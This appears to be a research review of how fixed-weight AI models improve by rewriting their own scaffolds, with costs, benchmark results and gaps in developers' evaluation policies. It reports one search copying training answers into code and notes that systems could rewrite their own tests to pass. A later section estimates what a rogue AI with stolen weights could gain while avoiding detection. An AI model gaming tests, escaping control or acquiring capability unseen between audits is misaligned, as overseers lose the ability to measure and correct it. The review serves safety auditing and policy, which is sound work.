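Ten-round searches never beat five-round ones, and on Terminal-Bench Sol scored highest with a one-round search. If gains compounded quickly, ten rounds should have done best. The comparison isn't clean, because the proposer sees only 12 records at a time in a ten-round search but all 120 in a one-round search. On GAIA2, the ten-round search copied answers from its training tasks into the code. Terminal-Bench had only 29 held-out tasks, so small differences in its scores mean little.

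*Self-Harness* also uses one model for both jobs, but it checks each edit before accepting it. A program groups the failures by cause, and the model proposes several small edits. The search keeps an edit only if it raises the number of solved tasks in at least one of two task sets and lowers it in neither. On 64 selected Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, the average score rose from 42.2 to 53.9 percent for MiniMax M2.5, from 18.0 to 36.7 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 46.1 to 57.0 for GLM-5. Even the weakest model improved its scaffold, probably because the rule rejected its bad edits. The search used both task sets to choose edits, so some of the gain may be luck.

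The proposer in *Self-Harness* may benefit little from its own edits. Xu points out that the proposer receives text and returns a plan, which a separate program applies to the scaffold. The accepted edits were also about solving tasks. For MiniMax, they told the agent to create the required output file early, use the correct format for images, and change its approach after 50 tool calls. None of these would obviously help a model decide what to edit next, so in practice the system is close to the second loop.

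Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, also kept their proposer fixed, despite the title. Their scaffold is a text that describes what each agent in a team does and what the agents pass to each other. After each attempt at a task, a model judges whether the result is better than the last one, and the proposer uses the history of these judgements to revise the text. The 30 tasks were made-up machine-learning research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

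After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting beat the same model at its maximum setting on 20 of the 30 tasks, and the final run cost 7 percent less. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Anthropic's built-in multi-agent mode after two rounds, at about 60 percent lower cost. These savings look smaller once the cost of the search is included, because each scaffold is specific to one task and the earlier rounds had to attempt that task too. The judge also used the same criteria to guide the edits and pick the winner, which favours the edited scaffolds.

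Sonnet's gains levelled off after two to four rounds and did not consistently close the gap to the stronger Opus 4.7. The edits also became smaller. Lee and colleagues compared the wording of successive scaffolds on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. The first revision scored 0.82 against the original, and the next three scored 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 against the versions before them. This suggests that r is well below 1, although a small change in wording could still have a large effect.

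### Why gains fade

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a general criterion for when such loops must level off. Suppose that no change within the system's reach can take its quality above some limit B. If quality starts at V₀ and round t adds a gain of g_t, which is never negative, then

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An endless series of gains can have a finite total only if the gains shrink toward zero. An agent that starts at 60 percent on a benchmark can gain at most 40 points, so no more than eight rounds can add 5 points or more.

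If the set of changes a system can make to its scaffold stays the same, the system can do no better than the best of them. To get past this limit, it has to keep adding to the set, for example by writing a tool that makes new kinds of change possible. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an agent that writes a script for testing one part of a program in isolation, which lets it make repairs in later rounds that it previously had no way to check. But adding to the set is not enough on its own to escape the limit, because the gains may still shrink.

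The criterion is mathematically sound but hard to test on a benchmark. A percentage score can't exceed 100, so gains must eventually shrink whether or not the set of changes grows. They would shrink even for a system that retrained its weights every night. A flat curve on a capped benchmark therefore doesn't rule out open-ended growth. A better test would use a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task an agent can complete.

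The measurements in the paper have this problem and others. Two Claude models revised their patches for 55 bugs over four rounds, with the scaffold fixed. The average gain per revision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

For Sonnet, each gain was a little over 0.4 times the one before, while Haiku's ratio went from 0.37 to 0.92. But the loop stopped working on a bug once its tests passed, and solved bugs counted as zero gain in later rounds. The remaining bugs were also harder. For these reasons, the average gain would have fallen even without a fixed limit on what the agent could reach.

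Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked at 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code altered tended to fall over the session. In the fitted curve, each saved change was about 0.77 times as large as the one before. Human programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, with a ratio of 0.86. People usually make large changes first and then polish, so shrinking edits are not a sign that the AI had reached a limit.

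### A ceiling set by the weights

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply the criterion to models with fixed weights. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can bring new changes within reach while the weights stay the same, and that any given weights have a highest quality that no scaffold the model could build would exceed. A system with fixed weights must therefore level off at or below that ceiling, and can raise the ceiling only by changing the model. Before then, its gains need not shrink steadily and could even speed up for a while.

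The second assumption contains most of the conclusion, and it doesn't indicate how high the ceiling is. A model that can write any program could in principle build software far more capable than itself. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that their system could potentially build any computable machine. In practice, the model has to think of the right program, recognise that it works and do both within its budget. Luna failed at the second of these. The ceiling for a strong model might be just above today's scaffolds or far beyond them, and none of these experiments can show which.

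The first assumption has some direct support, since tuned scaffolds have let models solve a few tasks that they had failed in 64 or 128 earlier attempts. This shows that changing the scaffold once can expand the range of tasks a model can solve, but not that a system can keep expanding it.

According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, leading developers' safety frameworks test models in strong scaffolds but mostly schedule new tests around training, such as after a round of post-training. A system that rewrote its scaffold between tests could gain abilities without triggering a new test. The researchers recommend that auditors also track whether the scaffold is adding to its own tools. A system that can rewrite its tests needs particular care, because it can raise its score by making them easier.

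Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that could separate the explanations, but they did not run it. It would keep one model fixed and put it in four scaffolds:

1. no tools;
2. the ability to run tests;
3. the ability to search the code as well;
4. the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

Every scaffold would face the same tasks for the same number of rounds, with no early stopping. The researchers would record the gain per round and pass@k. If the first three scaffolds plateaued at different levels, that would support the view that a scaffold can extend what a fixed model reaches. If only the fourth kept improving during a run, self-written tools would be the likely reason. If all four reached the same level, checking the model alone would miss nothing, at least for scaffolds like these.

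## What the gains offer a system that cannot retrain

Most companies and universities can afford to run a strong open model but not to train one. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would probably be in the same position. All of them could still improve the model's results with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and scaffolds. How much they could gain depends on how much of each resource a method uses and which resource runs out first.

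### Running a strong model

The chips that run a model have to hold all its weights in memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight H100s can hold the model with 140 gigabytes left for the contexts of tasks in progress. At 16 bits per weight, the same model needs at least 25 H100s.

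A server can process a limited number of tokens a day, and most enhancements of a fixed model use more compute per answer. If the server can give 1,000 plain answers a day, it can give only 100 with a method that takes ten times as much inference compute. With the LATS agent, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes about 80 times as much, it can give 12 or 13.

People without a server can pay a provider for tokens. Xu lists GLM-5.3, an open model, at $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for input the provider has already processed and stored, and $4.40 for output. An attempt at one of Xu's held-out tasks cost $0.85 on average at those prices and took about 19 minutes. A provider spreads the cost of its chips over many customers, so somebody with their own server would have to keep it busy to match that price.

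### The price of a scaffold search

A search uses tokens for two things: attempts at the search tasks, and the proposer's work on the edits.

| Search | Attempts at tasks | Tokens for attempts | Tokens for edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, GLM-5.3-Flash | 300 | 395 million | 29 million | $23 |
| Xu, GLM-5.3 | 300 | 458 million | 24 million | $290 |
| Xu, GPT-5.6 Sol (cheapest of three runs) | 300 | 186 million | 13 million | $203 |
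| AutoSaddler on GAIA2, Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1,000 | 558 million | 144 million | $568 for the edits alone |
| *Hyperagents*, paper review and robotics | up to 10,600 | 51 million | 33 million | not published |

The attempts usually cost far more than the edits. With GLM-5.3, the edits accounted for only $12 of the $290. The *Hyperagents* search by Zhang and colleagues could make many more attempts because its tasks were short. Reviewing one paper took about 5,000 tokens, while one GAIA2 task in the AutoSaddler search took more than 100 times as many. Park and colleagues priced only AutoSaddler's edits. At GLM-5.3's prices, the attempts would have added about $180 to $800, depending on how much of the input the provider could reuse.

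Testing each edit on a few tasks before running the full set saves most of this money. AutoSaddler tried each edit on six tasks and ran the 65 development tasks only if the edit helped. It reached 67.7 percent on the development tasks after 391 attempts. Meta-Harness, which ran all 140 search tasks for every candidate, peaked at 61.5 percent after 1,400 attempts.

### A budget of $1,000

Suppose an operator has $1,000 and 500 tasks like Xu's, and GLM-5.3 solves 53.8 percent of them in a minimal scaffold. Attempting all 500 once costs about $426, which leaves $574 for improvements. The table assumes an attempt costs the same in every scaffold.

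| Change | Added cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 extra tokens of instructions, sent 20 times per attempt | $1 to $7 | Small, unless they prevent a common mistake |
| Claude Code instead of the minimal scaffold | Nothing to build | About 26 more tasks solved |
| Five-round scaffold search | $290 | About 26 more tasks solved |
| One more attempt at every task | $426 | Depends on the checker |
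| 99 more attempts at every task | $42,200 | Depends on the checker |

Installing an existing scaffold gains as much here as searching for a new one. A search makes more sense when nobody has built a good scaffold for the work, or when there are many tasks to run. The search costs about $11 per extra success over 500 tasks, but 55 cents over 10,000 if the gain holds.

A reliable test makes repeated attempts cheaper as well as more useful. After one pass in the better scaffold, about 205 tasks remain unsolved. With a test, the operator can retry only those, at $175 a round, and the remaining $574 pays for three rounds. Without a test, the operator doesn't know which tasks failed and would have to retry all 500, and the money won't cover two rounds of that.

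For somebody with their own server, the main limit is time. At 19 minutes per attempt, a server that handles one attempt at a time needs almost a week to try every task once and nearly two years to try every task 100 times. A server can work on several tasks at once, but extra attempts still displace other work.

An operator who can't train a model may also be able to download a newer one that somebody else has trained, provided they have access to it and it fits in memory. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recommend upgrading the model before adding more agents. In their bug-repair runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all the tests on 29 to 38 percent of the bugs, depending on the kind of feedback, and Sonnet on 71 to 75 percent.

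### The argument that cheap gains could go far

One person can afford scaffold research. Xu, an independent researcher, ran about 11,500 task attempts for roughly $11,000, while Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Scaffolds are also quick to test. Xu's five-round searches usually took 9 to 14 hours, whereas training a leading model took about three months in 2025.

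That difference in speed matters in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build software that makes the next systems better researchers. Progress would then accelerate without any extra chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine two obstacles: training a new model from scratch takes months, and research on algorithms often needs expensive experiments. They conclude that possible workarounds could still let this feedback loop keep accelerating progress.

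Tom Davidson examined the first obstacle in Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from a rough estimate that, without retraining, the efficiency of AI software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the training time must also halve. Developers can achieve that with a sixth doubling, which lets them train an equally good model on half the compute, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two, a much larger effect.

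Davidson also built a simple simulation, which gave longer delays. The times below run from the full automation of AI research to the point where simulated capabilities become infinite, though real systems would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 30 days | Retraining, first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
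| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delays are longer because the simulation starts with training runs that still take 30 or 100 days, whereas in the first analysis they have already become shorter as progress sped up. The simulation is also lenient, since training continues from the existing model and keeps the benefit of earlier work. In Ege Erdil's version, every new model has to start from scratch.

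The "no retraining" column is not a forecast for a system that can only edit its scaffold. It assumes that every better algorithm takes effect at once, as a better prompt or tool would, and that improvements never run out. Davidson thinks better enhancements and more efficient inference could allow very fast progress without retraining, but the simulation doesn't estimate how much they could add. The simulated laboratory also performs 10^27 operations a day, more than a million times what a server with eight H100 chips can perform.

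### What holds the gains back

So far, experiments with fixed models show little sign of runaway progress. Tuned scaffolds mostly made models more reliable on tasks they could already solve, and the gains from systems that edited themselves levelled off.

The cost of feedback is another obstacle, because measuring an improvement can cost more than finding it. Xu spent about $2,000 on searches and $9,000 on evaluation. With GLM-5.3, testing one scaffold on the held-out tasks cost about $430, so testing both the new scaffold and the old one cost about three times as much as the search. Even then, the 95 percent interval around the 5.3-point gain ran from 1.4 to 9.1 points.

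Halving the width of such an interval takes four times as many tasks. To distinguish a 2-point gain from zero, Xu would have needed nearly four times as many tasks, at a cost of about $3,200. For a 1-point gain, the cost would have been about $13,000. Each further improvement therefore becomes more expensive to confirm as a system uses up the large ones. A system can skip the comparison, as Xu's did during its searches, but it may then keep harmful edits, as GPT-5.6 Luna did.

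These figures also depend on tasks that already have reliable graders. A system that does ordinary work for customers may get no feedback except complaints from some of them.

### AI systems outside human control

The same costs would affect an AI system that ran without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this robustness to increase, and developers have released stronger models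 since.

METR has also studied rogue replication, in which agents multiply and acquire resources outside their developer's control. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary of that work, reports that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. The summary adds that METR nevertheless prioritized tests of general autonomy and adaptation over a specific test threshold for this threat.

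A rogue system with stolen weights and a few rented servers could install a good public scaffold immediately. A long search or hundreds of attempts per task would take computing time away from whatever it did to pay for the servers and avoid detection. It could probably get the gains that need little compute quickly, but those that need a lot would depend on how much hardware it could get and keep.

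### Why limits on training runs miss these gains

A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute does not cover work on scaffolds. Xu's search with GLM-5.3 processed about 480 million tokens. If the model uses 40 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight, the search took about 4 × 10^19 operations. Even if the rule counted inference as well as training, a threshold of 10^25 operations would be about 250,000 times as high.

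Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Most of a scaffold search is ordinary attempts at tasks, so a limit low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of normal business use. Fine-tuning can also fall below such a limit, since it sometimes costs less than 0.01 percent of the original training, or under $5,000 for a model that cost $50 million to train. Regulators who want to cover these gains have to look at what the finished system can do.

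### Strong scaffolds and a safety margin

Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model solves 55 percent of a set of tasks. Xu measured GLM-5.3 at 53.8 percent in the minimal scaffold and 58.9 percent in Claude Code, so the choice of scaffold would determine whether the developer had to add them. GPT-5.6 Luna did far worse in a scaffold it wrote itself than in Codex, so letting the model write its own is not a safe substitute for using a good existing one. An evaluator should therefore try several scaffolds and use the highest score.

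Evaluators can also count how many attempts end in a technical failure. On the five benchmarks that Xu kept out of the search, 15.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in the minimal scaffold ended in an error, usually because the context had grown too long, compared with none in Codex. A high error rate means the score partly measures faults in the scaffold.

Developers' rules for testing models already call for good scaffolds, according to a review by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 requires "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that the test reflects the systems people are likely to build with the model. OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, specifies the best scaffolds available at the time and treats any single test as a lower bound on what the model may later do.

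That is why Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety margin, but nobody has a reliable way to set its size. The same tools can help far more on one benchmark than on another, so a margin that suits one ability could be much too small for another. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that Anthropic replaced its fixed margin with a requirement based on outcomes, reasoning that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

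### Changes between assessments

Even a good test covers only the scaffolds that existed when it was run. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the end of a post-training run prompts a new assessment. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues list two triggers for Anthropic, a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated enhancements, although these may come from an older version of its policy. A six-month limit would eventually lead to a review of a new scaffold, but a search can produce one overnight. OpenAI's framework comes closest to closing this gap because it covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even one for internal use only, though OpenAI decides what counts as substantial.

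Testing software can have a similar gap. Inspect, an open framework from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an agent a shell and Python, and can also run Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The agent can write new tools as it works. Inspect precisely records the scaffold at the start, including its tools and software environment, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that its standard unit of testing does not record whether the agent became able to do more during the run.

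The recommended practice of tracking whether a system adds to its own tools would produce some false alarms, since a system can add tools and still stop improving. The kind of edit may help auditors decide where to look. In the AutoSaddler search, changes to code fixed 55 percent of the failing tasks and broke 8 percent of the working ones. Changes to prompts, tool descriptions and other text fixed 58 percent but broke 17 percent, so an auditor who reviewed only code would miss many harmful edits. New tools improved results on their own batch of tasks 83 percent of the time, more often than any other kind of edit, although this figure comes from only a handful of edits.

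The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Much of the damage to Luna's scaffold came from reducing how much text it kept. A better safeguard is to rerun a fixed set of tests after every change, with the tests stored where the system cannot edit them, as Zhang and colleagues did. On tasks like Xu's, 60 attempts with GLM-5.3 would cost about $51. They would reliably detect only changes of around 9 points or more, but that is enough to flag a sudden large gain.
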